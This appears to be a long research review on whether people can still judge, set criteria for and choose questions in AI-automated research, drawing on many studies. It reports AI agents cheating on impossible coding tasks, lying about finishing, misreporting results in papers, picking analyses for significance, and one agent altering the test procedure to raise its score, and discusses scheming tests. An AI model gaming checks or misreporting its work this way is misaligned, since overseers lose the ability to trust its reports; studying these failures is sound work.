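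## Whether people who no longer do the research can judge it

The quality of an audit depends on the people who carry it out. The sycophancy team has to decide whether each new chatbot meets the criterion and whether the criterion still captures honest behaviour. A script can often check the first, but the second takes judgment. People who can't answer these questions don't control the research, even if they wrote all the criteria. As agents take over the experiments, the people who have to make that judgment will have done less and less research themselves.

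### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Some research is much easier to judge than other research. Following Jan Leike, Bowkis and colleagues place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. People can verify success on crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, and experts reliably agree about it. Deciding what a paper's results imply is near the fuzzy end.

A fuzzy task can still be easy to judge. Almost everyone can recognise a picture of a bus, but hardly anyone could define what makes it one. Bowkis and colleagues worry instead about fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically wrong. For example, 19th-century physicists widely accepted that light travels through a medium called the aether, although they had no good evidence for it.

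New experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity eventually led physicists to give up the aether. Later work tends to correct such mistakes in fields where hypotheses are easy to test, but less reliably in fields like psychology. Bowkis and colleagues think people can't count on later correction in alignment research, because a company might release a dangerous model before anyone discovers that its safety assessment was wrong.

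### Why AI's mistakes may be harder to catch

Human research contains undetected mistakes too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect that mistakes in automated research will be harder to find.

1. Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones people miss.
2. Agents make mistakes that no person would make, and reviewers may not think to look for them. An agent might put a test for scheming, the covert pursuit of a hidden goal, in a file called "scheming_test.py", which gives the test away to the model taking it.
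3. Copies of one model share the same training, so their mistakes are more alike than those of separate human teams.
4. Agents produce far more research, which leaves less time to review each piece and makes it harder to see how the pieces depend on each other.
5. Some solutions may rest on arguments that people can't follow at all.

Arguments that nobody can follow are a worry about future AI, but there is more evidence that current models produce work that only looks successful, especially on hard tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29% of samples. But evaluators caught all of these cases, so the figures don't show how much bad work gets past people.

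### Ten reassuring papers

A set of correct papers can still lead people to a wrong conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each with evidence that a new model isn't scheming. Together they look convincing, but they may all depend on the same theory of how AI models behave.

For example, suppose a company initially thinks a model is equally likely to be scheming or harmless. A harmless model would pass every study, and a scheming one would pass each study half the time. The model passes ten studies. If the studies are independent, a scheming model had only a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing them all, so the probability that this model is scheming falls to about 0.1%.

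Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, and that if it is, a scheming model would pass every study. The chance of a scheming model passing all ten is then

0.1 + 0.9 × (½)¹⁰ ≈ 0.101

and the probability that this model is scheming is 0.101 / 1.101, or about 9%. That is roughly 90 times the first estimate. Ten more studies based on the same theory would barely lower it.

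A reviewer who checked the papers one at a time might find nothing wrong with any of them. The company could ask an agent to pick out the few papers that matter most, but then it would depend on the agent's judgment. Bowkis and colleagues think safety engineers' methods for mapping how pieces of evidence depend on one another could help, but somebody still has to notice that the papers share a theory before adding it to the map.

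### Judging the work and judging how AI produced it

Carlsmith is more hopeful, partly because people can evaluate both a piece of work and the process that led to it. Someone who wants to know whether a string theory textbook is accurate can check its chapters or find out who wrote it and how. Most people do some of each. A researcher trusts a colleague's analysis partly because she knows the colleague was trying to get it right, and she has less evidence that an AI was trying to.

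People can judge the work itself by dividing it into parts that are easier to check, and by having AI systems criticise it or debate it in front of them. Carlsmith doubts that this always works, because a huge team of people with no training in physics probably couldn't assess new work in string theory, however finely they divided the job. But he is asking only whether people can evaluate AI research that is as good as the best human experts' work, which is much easier than evaluating research far beyond that level.

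To judge the process, people can study how a model behaves when it moves from work they can check to work they can't. Suppose they can grade physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not 3. They could train a model on level 1 and use its performance on level 2 as evidence of how it would do on level 3. Carlsmith accepts that a scheming model could defeat this test. One reader of his essay pointed out that an honest model could too, if it had learned to give answers that look right to people. On levels 1 and 2, those answers would also be right, so the test wouldn't reveal the problem.

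Another reader gave an example from biology. Published estimates of how quickly the brain reabsorbs certain neurotransmitters differed by a factor of about ten, and repeating the experiments would only have produced the same conflicting estimates. The reader attributed the difference to one of the experiments not measuring what its authors assumed. Carlsmith replied that if an AI suggested this explanation, people could probably test it. The reader answered that people can check a flaw once an AI has named it, but can't check an AI's claim that an analysis has no important gaps.

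The sycophancy team learns almost nothing when an AI reviewer finds no flaws in its script, unless the team already knows how often that reviewer misses them.

### When the paper doesn't match the experiment

Several groups have measured how faithfully AI reports its own experiments. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that take a project from idea to finished paper. They invented the task, which was to sort strings of coloured shapes according to a hidden rule, so that it could not have been in either system's training data. They set up a separate test for each of four faults.

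| Fault | Test | What the systems did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy benchmarks | Offer 20 datasets under coded names | Agent Laboratory mostly took the first four on the list. The AI Scientist favoured easy ones when it could see earlier scores |
| Peeking at the test answers | Make 20% or 30% of the answers wrong, which limits what an honest system can score | Neither peeked, but some papers used reduced or invented data without saying so |
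| Reporting only the flattering measure | Offer two equally good measures and make one look worse | No sign of deliberate misuse, but choices depended on the order of the list |
| Picking experiments by their test scores | Swap the test scores of five experiments so that the worst looks best | Both picked the worst one more often |

The last fault was the clearest. The AI Scientist never chose the worst of the five experiments when the scores were genuine, but chose it 49% of the time after the scores were swapped. Agent Laboratory's rate rose from 1% to 10%. A reader of the finished paper would see only the chosen experiment.

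Luo and colleagues then tested whether an AI auditor could spot the faults. For each fault, they collected 200 projects, half with the fault, and planted some of the faults by hand. From the paper alone, the auditor was right 51% of the time, which is about chance. With the logs and code as well, it was right 74% of the time. It caught 78% of the faulty projects but also flagged 30% of the sound ones. At those rates, if only one project in ten were faulty, 1,000 projects would produce about 350 flags, and roughly 270 would be false alarms. The auditor was a small model from 2025, so a current one might do much better. The researchers didn't test human auditors.

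In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had people check papers written by AI agents. Three newer agents wrote 117 papers from computer science topics and brief guidelines. An AI reviewer that saw only the manuscripts gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, slightly above its average for human submissions to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Other AI reviewers that could also inspect the code and logs scored the agents' papers 0.4 to 0.9 points lower, though some of that drop may come from the change of reviewer.

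Two of the researchers then compared each paper with the files behind it. They found results or settings that didn't match in 5% of the papers by OpenAI's Codex, 31% of Claude Code's and 77% of Kimi Code's. They judged none of the 117 papers good enough for a top conference. The range suggests misreporting depends heavily on the agent, so better agents may do much less of it. But the reviewer that saw only manuscripts gave Claude Code a higher average score than Codex, even though Claude Code misreported far more often.

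In 82.5% of the 800 runs in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the agent found a critical problem during its own review and then reported the conclusion unchanged. The study ran eight combinations of model and software on 100 tasks each, drawn mostly from recent science. In one run, the task was to learn from data how to solve a type of equation. The agent found the solution to one equation in the instructions and submitted it without looking at the data.

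An AI judge assigned these labels. On 50 runs that experts had also labelled, its agreement with them was 0.75, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A simpler AI judge that saw only the transcript reached 0.53. Fei and colleagues are less confident in the category that includes the 82.5%, because deciding whether an agent responded properly to a flaw takes more judgment than comparing a report with a file.

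If the figure is roughly right, it is partly good news for human reviewers. The agent has written down what is wrong, so people with access to the files can find it, and software could reject a report until the agent fixed the problem or changed its conclusion. Fei and colleagues point out that neither approach can help with a hypothesis the agent never considered, because it wouldn't appear in the files.

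### Choosing the analysis that gives the right answer

An agent can also mislead people by reporting a correct calculation that it picked for its result. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for one compelling, defensible finding. A single analysis chosen in advance would look statistically significant 5% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time, about as often as someone who ran 15 independent tests and reported the best one. GPT-6.1-Sol did so 88% of the time, and the highest rate among the four agents tested was 98%.

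The request invited this, and a person might well have responded in the same way. But agents have an advantage over people here, because nobody can wipe a scientist's memory and have her start again. Gunsilius and colleagues rerun the agent many times on parts of the data and count how often it chooses the same analysis. They calculate

λ = (how often it chooses the analysis when the result looks favourable) / (how often it chooses it overall)

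and the corrected p-value is λ times the reported one. Suppose an agent reports a p-value of 0.03, meaning that chance alone would produce a result this strong 3% of the time. If the agent chooses that analysis on 60% of the favourable samples but only 25% of all samples, λ is 2.4 and the corrected value is 0.072, which misses the usual threshold of 0.05.

In simulations, the correction reduced the rate of false findings to nearly 5%. It requires many extra runs, and it works only if the agent behaves consistently and the researcher didn't rewrite the prompt after seeing results. The agents' own attempts to correct for the number of analyses they had tried didn't solve the problem. One model, GPT-6-Luna, explicitly tried to limit its search but was still 2.42 times as likely to choose an analysis when the result was significant.

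Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, found a different weakness. They asked Claude Code and Codex whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, using data that 73 human teams had already analysed. When the prompt told Claude Code to look for results that supported the hypothesis, it declared the hypothesis supported in 90% of runs, up from 10%, though its estimates stayed almost the same. Giving the agents an anti-immigration view changed their methods but not their overall estimates or verdicts, whereas the human researchers' views had been associated with their conclusions.

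Claude Code did this mainly by leaving out the rule for turning estimates into a verdict. Such a rule might be that the hypothesis is supported if four of six estimates are negative and significant. This rule is a success criterion, and someone who had set it in advance could have applied it to the unchanged estimates and seen that the verdict was wrong, which they could not have known from reading only the conclusion.

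Fixing everything in advance would prevent most of this selection, but it conflicts with criteria drift, in which people learn what they want by looking at results. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* proposes a standard that leaves room for exploration. Agents would mainly look for ways a claim could fail, instead of building the most persuasive case for it.

### How much expertise a judge needs

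All these checks require people who know what to look for. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) is the largest source of data on what expertise adds, covering about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, including what counts as done, but only about 20% of the decisions about how to do it.

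Claude rated how much each user seemed to know about the task and whether the session had succeeded, and looked for firm evidence such as passing tests or the user's explicit approval. Users it rated as novices achieved verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. In sessions that ran into trouble, the rate was 4% for novices and 15% for experts. Novices were about three times as likely as everyone else to give up on a troubled session without producing any code.

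Professional background mattered much less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs succeeded 34% of the time and people in other jobs 29%. An accountant who knows exactly what a script has to enforce can direct Claude well without knowing how to program. Most of the benefit came from a working grasp of the subject, and deep mastery added little, which is encouraging for people who no longer do the technical work.

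The study is weaker evidence about judging finished work. Claude rated expertise and success from the same transcripts, and it judged expertise partly by what users asked it to verify. Those requests also tend to produce the firm evidence that counts as success, so the two ratings are partly linked. A session can be rated a success because the user wrongly approved bad work, or a failure because an expert spotted the flaw. Anthropic couldn't see what happened to the work afterwards. Many of the experts presumably learned their subject before they had agents to help, so the study doesn't show whether people keep that knowledge once they stop using it.

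### Losing the skill

Doctors provide some of the best evidence that people can lose the ability to judge. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres in Poland that had started using AI to spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. They looked only at examinations done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. This is a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

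The researchers compared two periods and didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the difference. Only 19 doctors took part, all experienced, and the study doesn't show whether they would recover with practice. Spotting a growth on a screen is also a quick visual skill, very different from working out whether an experiment supports its conclusion. The study is a reason to measure researchers' skills as they hand over work, but it can't be used to predict how fast those skills will fade.

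Unlike the doctors, who already had their skill, new researchers may never learn to judge research well. Researchers usually learn to judge experiments by running their own for years and finding out why they failed, but agents now do much of the work that juniors used to learn from. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) warns that agents could de-skill new scientists before they have the judgment to use them well. It also predicts that junior scientists will worry about institutions spending money on AI instead of staff.

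A shortage of judges would take a long time to appear. Suppose 100 people enter a field each year, 40 of them become competent judges after ten years, and each then works for another 25. The field has 1,000 judges. If it halves its intake, the number of judges stays the same for a decade. For the next 25 years, 20 people become judges each year while 40 retire, which leaves 500. Once someone notices the shortage, training more judges would take another ten years.

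This assumes that people can learn to judge research only by doing it. If a working understanding is enough, as Anthropic's coding data suggest, training could be shorter and the shortage smaller. DeepMind proposes that science students spend some of their training without agents, as mathematics students still prove theorems unaided. That would preserve some skill, but employers have little reason to pay for slower work if the benefit comes ten years later and perhaps at another company.

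### More results than anyone can review

Even excellent judges can review only so much research. Google DeepMind describes a validation bottleneck, in which agents make ideas abundant and cheap while testing them remains slow and expensive. Cells take time to grow no matter how many hypotheses an agent proposes. Mathematicians can let a computer check a formal proof, but they still have to understand it. DeepMind's Thang Luong expects "proof indigestion" as AI produces results faster than people can review them.

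An experiment can sometimes spare people a difficult judgment. Gary Peltz, a researcher at Stanford, was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. He picked two, and DeepMind's Co-Scientist agent picked three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of his showed any benefit, while two of the AI's blocked the scarring. Peltz could use these results to compare the picks without being a better judge of drugs than the AI, but he did need to know that the test was a reasonable guide to what would happen in patients. This is a single case, which DeepMind chose as a positive example.

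Peer reviewers have the same problem, with less chance to test their judgments against nature. They used to treat good writing as a sign of careful work, but AI can now write well about careless work too. In response, some funders are relying more on the person than the document. The UK's Medical Research Council, for example, has brought back interviews for shortlisted applicants. DeepMind notes that such changes could favour established scientists or raise costs.

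The studies of AI-written papers show that reviewers need to read the logs and code as well as the paper, which adds to their workload. The 800 runs that Fei and colleagues examined contain about 73,000 actions. One person spending 30 seconds on each action, 40 hours a week, would take about 15 weeks to read them all.

Reviewers could read a random sample instead. If a tenth of all reports have a serious flaw, and the reviewers recognise such flaws when they see them, fully checking 30 reports gives them a 96% chance of finding at least one. The company would then know that its agents need better supervision, though not which of the unread reports are flawed. Sampling is therefore enough for projects that can tolerate a few bad results, but not for a safety assessment that depends on every piece of evidence being sound.

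### Whether AI can help people judge

AI could do much of the reviewing, since it can read every log. Google DeepMind wants journals and funders to let human reviewers use agents, starting with objective tasks such as finding errors. Its Aletheia system pairs an agent that writes proofs with another that checks them for mistakes and sends them back for revision. In February 2026, Aletheia solved six of ten unpublished research problems in the inaugural First Proof challenge.

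AI research could also be easier to check than human research. Agents leave complete records and people can rerun them, as Gunsilius and colleagues did. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) proposes building automated research around a "chain of evidence" to prevent invented citations, irreproducible scores and descriptions that don't match the code. If every number in a paper linked to the run that produced it, a reviewer could check the important ones in minutes.

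These proposals help more with detecting false statements about what an agent did than with deciding whether it did the right thing. A report on the stubborn chatbot could link every figure to a real test and still recommend a model that ignores valid corrections.

AI reviewers may also share the blind spots of the agents they review. If two reviewers each miss 20% of flaws, 4% get past both when their mistakes are independent, but 20% do when they miss the same ones. Bowkis and colleagues think dividing a hard judgment into parts helps as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they call it an open question how often that is true of alignment research.

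None of these studies directly tests whether AI help makes people better judges. Most compare AI reviewers' judgments with labels that people had already assigned. A person who accepts everything an AI recommends would score as well as the AI, but would have no real authority over the decision.

### An experiment that could settle it

Bowkis and colleagues suggest two kinds of test material. One is finished research that a model can't have seen in training, so the experimenters know the right answer but the AI doesn't. The other is work that experts in a field can judge easily and outsiders can't. They also suggest having one team use agents to hide errors in a set of papers and another team try to find them with AI help.

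A study could test whether researchers keep their judgment when they stop running experiments themselves. For two years, researchers chosen at random would work only through agents, while the rest would go on running some of their own experiments. Both groups would then judge the same projects, some with planted flaws. They would decide whether each result met its criterion and, separately, whether the criterion fitted the project's aim. Some would see only the paper, some would also see the logs and code, and some would have an AI reviewer as well. The AI reviewer would also judge every project without human help.

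The study would need about 290 judgments of flawed work from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 70% in the share of flaws caught, and more if each person made several judgments. Researchers would also need to repeat it with newer agents, because the flaws that people catch today may be the ones that training removes.

If the researchers who had worked only through agents did as well as the others, people could still judge experiments at least a couple of years after they stopped doing them. If they did worse alone but equally well with an AI reviewer, their judgment would depend on how reliable that reviewer was. If the AI reviewer did just as well without them, they would not make the decision more accurate, though the company might still require their signature.

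## Whether AI can write criteria and choose questions as well as people

AI agents already write some of the tests that other agents have to pass. They also propose research questions, but it is harder to tell how well they do this. A test is clearly bad if bad work passes it, but showing that a question was a poor choice would require knowing what the same people and computers would have discovered by working on something else.

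### From a brief to a set of tests

The Tokyo company Sakana AI has built a system that can draft most of a project's criteria. *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A researcher writes a brief, and AI agents take the following steps.

1. A design agent turns the brief into an experimental design, which covers the method, the computing budget and how to score the results. Another agent reviews the design and repairs any problems.
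2. A drafting agent writes a starting program and two evaluators. The search evaluator scores every attempt while the agents work, and the final evaluator scores only the program they end up with.
3. Software checks that the evaluators run. An AI judge then checks that they are scientifically faithful, independent of each other and based on different data. Drafts that fail go back for repair.
4. For each new idea, an ideation agent writes a hypothesis that could turn out to be false, a plan and a set of rubrics, which list what the work has to do. It can't run experiments itself. A separate agent carries out the plan and has to give evidence that it met each rubric.

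Given the brief "make this model less sycophantic", the drafting agent might write the 1,000-question script as its search evaluator and a similar quiz with new questions as its final evaluator. The stubborn chatbot would pass both, unless the AI judge noticed that neither included cases where the user's correction is valid.

So far, agents can draft simple tasks, such as packing circles tightly into a space. For larger tasks, they may fail to produce a program, evaluators and instructions that fit the rest of the system, so people prepared the five tasks in Sakana's main evaluation by hand. This is mostly an engineering problem that better coding agents may soon fix, and it doesn't show that the agents choose the wrong things to measure.

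The rubrics also have less influence than the score. An agent completes its assignment by passing every rubric, but the system can build on any correct program with a higher score, even one that fails its rubrics.

In one project, agents had to improve a program that trains a small model to solve maths problems. In two of three runs, an agent built on the model Kimi K3 changed the way the small model took the test, for example by letting it answer each question several times and submit its most common answer. This raised the score without improving the training. The instructions called for a better training algorithm but did not require the test procedure to stay the same, and no rubric covered it. The evaluator and the rubric checks missed the change, and people found it only when they audited the runs by hand. By contrast, OpenAI's Codex followed the instructions so strictly that it never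 adjusted any settings after changing the algorithm, which held back its progress.

Lange and colleagues conclude that people's role is shifting towards specifying a "research contract", made up of the task, its evaluators and the rubrics for each stage. They expect precise specification and auditing to become central research skills. But they also want the system to draft tasks reliably, because that would remove the last manual step between a brief and an automated project. If they succeeded, people would write the brief and audit the results, and AI would draft most of the contract.

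Their most successful project shows what people contributed to the contract. It aimed to train neural networks without backpropagation, the standard training method, and the resulting paper was accepted at a conference on artificial life. The researchers wrote the initial rubrics, one of which banned hidden use of the software that performs backpropagation. Without that rule, an agent could have scored well by secretly using the method the project was meant to avoid. Lange and colleagues didn't test whether an agent that knew the aim would have written the same rule.

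### Criteria fixed before a measurement

AI agents in a Yokohama physics laboratory wrote criteria and then applied them to their own work. *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (Mansouri, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agents controlled an instrument that sends microwave pulses to defects in a diamond and measures the light that comes back. The agent acting as principal investigator, the scientist in charge of a project, proved that *L*² + 1 calibration measurements are enough to predict the response to any sequence of up to *L* pulses, and that fewer can't guarantee it. For three pulses that means 10 measurements, where the original proposal had allowed for 91.

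To test this, the agents planned to predict four signals from ten calibration measurements. The principal investigator rejected the first design because ordinary interpolation would have predicted the same four signals, so success would not have supported the new theory. In the second design, interpolation predicted that a particular combination of the signals would be zero, while the theory predicted a nonzero value.

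Before the agents took any data, the principal investigator set ten accuracy criteria, such as requiring the combined signal to be within 20% of its predicted value. It also specified controls, such as checking that the signal stayed the same when every pulse's phase was shifted by the same amount.

The first full run met all ten accuracy criteria but failed the controls, and the principal investigator ruled it inconclusive. Another agent found that the signal had drifted up 7.6% during the morning and jumped another 2.9% at 11:48, when somebody switched on the lights. The agents changed how they collected the data but kept the criteria. The next full run met all the criteria and passed the controls, with a combined signal of 40.0 against a prediction of 39.7.

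This is good evidence that agents can write a demanding test and stick to it when an easier standard would have let them claim success. But it is a single study, and the theory made exact predictions, so criteria were much easier to write than they are for sycophancy. People also built the apparatus, set its safety limits and gave each agent instructions that included standards for evaluating its work. No human physicist wrote criteria for comparison.

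### How well AI-written tests match their aims

Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) had Claude write rubrics on a much larger scale in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*. In Replica, their collection of tasks, an agent has to reproduce 310 charts from 100 published papers without seeing the originals. People wrote a short general prompt, and Claude Opus 4.7 turned it into a separate rubric for each task. The rubrics cover how closely the new chart resembles the original, whether the work supports the paper's claim, whether the experiment tests that claim, how well the agent used its computing time, and whether it cheated.

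An AI judge scored the agents' work against these rubrics. For comparison, it also scored the work using one general prompt for every task, similar to the instructions the human graders received. Twenty researchers ranked some of the same work. Agreement was measured with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

| Rankings compared | τ | Pairs in the same order |
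|---|---|---|
| Judge with AI-written rubrics, run twice | 0.66 | 83% |
| Judge with the general prompt, run twice | 0.46 | 73% |
| Two people | 0.30 | 65% |
| Judge with AI-written rubrics and a person | 0.19 | about 60% |
| Judge with the general prompt and a person | 0.15 | about 58% |

The rubrics made the judge much more consistent but brought its judgments only slightly closer to people's. People often disagreed with each other, so even a perfect substitute for one of them would score only about 0.30 on agreement. Falck and colleagues chose these tasks because the two versions of the judge disagreed about them most, so agreement on ordinary tasks may be higher.

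They then trained an agent called Faraday using the rubrics, which it never saw. On the 41 attempts where the judge gave Faraday a strong advantage, people usually agreed. They preferred its work to both Claude's and Codex's 29 times, compared with about 14 expected by chance. But the study had no human-written rubrics, so it can't show whether Claude's were better or worse than an expert's.

Another experiment tested whether models can measure their own progress when nobody gives them a score. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had models design machine learning experiments and interpret the results, while a separate coding agent ran them. They measured each model's compute multiplier:

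compute multiplier = computing the best human expert needed to reach a score / computing the model needed to reach it

Four of the tasks also had a version in which the model received only a general description of the goal, with no scores and no sample of the test data. The models built their own tests in almost every run. Claude Opus 5.0 often used public datasets that matched its guess about the hidden test. The older Opus 4.5 mostly tested on training data it had set aside, and the results often predicted the real score poorly.

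Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, so it went from needing slightly less computing than the expert to nearly twice as much. Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts had the score, and they might have slowed down just as much without it. Still, the results suggest that a good measure of progress helps about as much as doubling the amount of computing, and that a model's own substitute doesn't yet make up for losing it.

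### Choosing the next step

Choosing the next step takes research taste, and it overlaps with revising criteria, because a researcher may have to notice that a test no longer serves its aim. Anthropic compared models' next steps with its researchers' in real sessions. The researchers had been working with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. Anthropic picked 129 moments when the researcher took a detour, showed various models the work up to that point, and had them suggest a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's was better. Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

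With 129 moments, each figure has a margin of error of eight or nine percentage points, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The judge also knew how the researcher's step had worked out, but nobody had tried the model's step. Somebody had already chosen the problem, so the result doesn't show how well Claude chooses questions.

*Sci∏vot* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, selected cases in which AI had made mistakes, and people scored higher than the models. For about six months, senior researchers ran agents on 26 projects in six fields and stepped in when the agents' judgment failed. The benchmark contains 248 of these interventions. For each one, a model reads the project's files and chooses between the agent's original plan and the researcher's correction, without knowing which is which. The correction counts as the right answer. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored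 63.5% at its highest-scoring setting. Thirteen PhD students and postdocs who were new to the projects, and who could use an AI assistant, scored 73.4%.

At medium reasoning effort, four of the five models scored below 50%. This doesn't show that they are worse than chance at research in general, because every case started with a plan that a person had rejected, and Sun and colleagues kept mainly cases on which the models' answers had varied.

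Neither benchmark fairly compares overall ability. Suppose a person and an AI each choose a good step 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. At moments when the person chose badly, the AI will still have a good suggestion 80% of the time, and vice versa. Either of two equally good researchers could therefore look far better than the other, depending on whose mistakes were used to pick the moments.

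The kinds of mistakes in Sci∏vot are more informative than the totals. In one project, a small model scored zero on three sets of coding problems, and the agent planned to repeat the test with a bigger model. The senior researcher told it to keep the small model and find suitable tasks. An audit then found that the fault was in the acceptance test the agent had been trying to score better on, because the scoring program had never extracted the model's answers from its text.

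Astra did fairly well when the evidence contained suspicious results, choosing correctly 72% of the time. It was right only 55% of the time when the agent had been testing the wrong claim or improving a proxy that didn't answer the project's question, which are the problems that people who revise criteria have to notice.

Access to the project's files lowered the models' average accuracy from 56% to 39%. The files contain the earlier agent's explanations, and the models tended to accept them. In the scoring case, Claude Opus 5 accepted an incorrect note that earlier checks had ruled out a scoring fault. Asking the models to reconsider didn't reliably help. A first review corrected 422 answers but made 302 correct ones wrong, and a second corrected 264 but made 305 correct ones wrong.

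These weaknesses may not last. Sun and colleagues point out that each case pairs a preferred plan with a rejected one, a standard format for training models, so the researchers' corrections could help automate their own work. Anthropic suggests that AI may learn research taste just as it learned to explain jokes, which it was once bad at. It also argues, on the same grounds as Clark, that AI research could keep speeding up even if Claude never develops good taste.

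### Better studies, but not clearly better questions

Models have improved fastest at designing experiments to answer a question that someone else has chosen. In the main version of TasteVal, where models can see a score, Claude Opus 5.5 had a compute multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. At least two experts attempted each of the eight tasks, and the comparison uses the best result. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, regardless of how much compute they used, has doubled only about every 15 months.

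Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 of the models' submissions by originality. None contained a component that was new to the literature, but neither did any of the experts' submissions. The experts were better at telling whether an improvement was real. The strongest of them measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored gains smaller than that variation, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

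The tasks were easy to score, and Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that the tasks don't test whether models can pick problems worth solving. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a less tidy test, in which agents had to answer research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents fell short even though people had chosen the questions for them.

For the SnyderBench test in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, political scientists Hall and Myers (2026) asked 19 models to propose studies of American politics, each with an important question and a credible way to answer it. The models saw summaries of 22 papers by James Snyder, a leading scholar in the field, as examples of good taste. PhD candidates and AI graders then compared each proposal with a condensed version of a Snyder paper, without knowing which was which. They judged separately which design was more convincing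 and which study would teach them more about something important.

GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's only 9% of the time, but designs from almost all the leading models released in 2026 won more often than they lost. Some of Snyder's papers are decades old, so part of this advantage may come from better methods the field has since adopted. The models' designs still mostly lost on the importance of the question.

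The human graders showed no consistent agreement about which questions were better. Hall and Myers suggest that question quality may not be a meaningful target in such a varied field, or that people may value a question partly because a person asked it. But graders can share a preference and still agree barely more often than chance. If each grader independently prefers Snyder's question 60% of the time, two graders will agree on only 52% of pairs (0.6² + 0.4²), yet hundreds of comparisons would still show a clear preference for Snyder's questions.

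In AI research, models seem to be weaker at choosing approaches than at choosing problems. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models write more than 90,000 proposals using only papers published up to the end of 2025. They checked how well the proposals matched papers that people published in the same four areas in 2026, and used how well those papers matched one another as a benchmark. The models' ideas reached only 18% of that human level, and generating up to 17 times as many proposals didn't come close to closing the gap. The models often picked the same problems as people did but seldom the same concrete approaches.

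IdeaTaste's result appears to contradict SnyderBench, where models were better at approaches than at questions. But IdeaTaste rewards choosing the same approach as other researchers, and a different one might work just as well. Several of the models it tested were also small, cheap versions. A proposal can also ask something unimportant about a problem that everyone is working on. IdeaTaste would count that as a partial match, while SnyderBench's graders would mark it down.

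Random error doesn't explain every difference between models' choices and people's. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) gave eight models 80 pairs of directions for further research. In each pair, a paper's authors had recommended one direction, and the other was a plausible alternative. On some pairs, models chose the alternative regardless of which option came first, and several models made the same choice. The models seem to have their own tastes, though the study can't show whether these are better than people's.

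Models may also be weak at recognising their own best ideas. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, had six models propose 415 small experiments based on recent papers, set a success threshold for each, and rank them. AI auditors judged 194 sound, valuable and new. The models' top choices matched the auditors' favourites more often than random picks, but Kanke couldn't show that they did better than choosing the experiment the model had written first.

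The agents in the diamond laboratory did better at rejecting ideas. Over about 30 hours, the principal investigator turned down 75 proposals because they were already known, illogical, unimportant or impossible to test. Of the first 56 proposals that weren't revisions, 52 relied on the same few ideas. After another agent banned those ideas, the next nine proposals explored seven new directions. But the winning question came from a revised proposal, and the principal investigator had instructions to pick the best revision unless none was novel, feasible or impactful. The rejections are therefore better evidence of high standards than the final choice is.

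### Whose taste counts

In most of these tests, people decide which answer counts as right, so a model with better taste than theirs would lose marks for disagreeing with them. Suppose the senior researchers behind a benchmark like Sci∏vot were right in 80% of their corrections. A model that always chose the better plan would score 80%, while a model that agreed with every correction, including the wrong ones, would score 100%. This suggests that the benchmarks measure how closely AI agrees with people, so they can show that a model has caught up with people but not that it has overtaken them.

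Agreement with people may instead be good evidence of quality, because experts have learned from experience which ideas work. Some results support this. The scoring program in Sci∏vot was broken, regardless of what anyone thought of the correction. Zhong and colleagues also asked experts to review proposals and published papers without knowing their source. The experts rated the AI's proposals lower, especially on their chance of success, and those that matched no human paper did worst. If these unmatched proposals had been overlooked opportunities, the experts should have rated some of them highly. But the experts may share their field's blind spots, and nobody ran the proposed experiments.

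The right reading depends on what the test measures. For a method or a next step, someone can carry out both options and compare the results, as TasteVal does with whole projects, so people's opinions are only a substitute for the outcome, and AI could prove them wrong. But the value of a question depends partly on what people want to know. A model might show that a question has an answer and that the answer would be useful, but whether it deserves funding over another question is partly up to the people who pay for the research or live with its results. If so, their agreement is part of what makes it a good question.

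### When human drafting would stop adding anything

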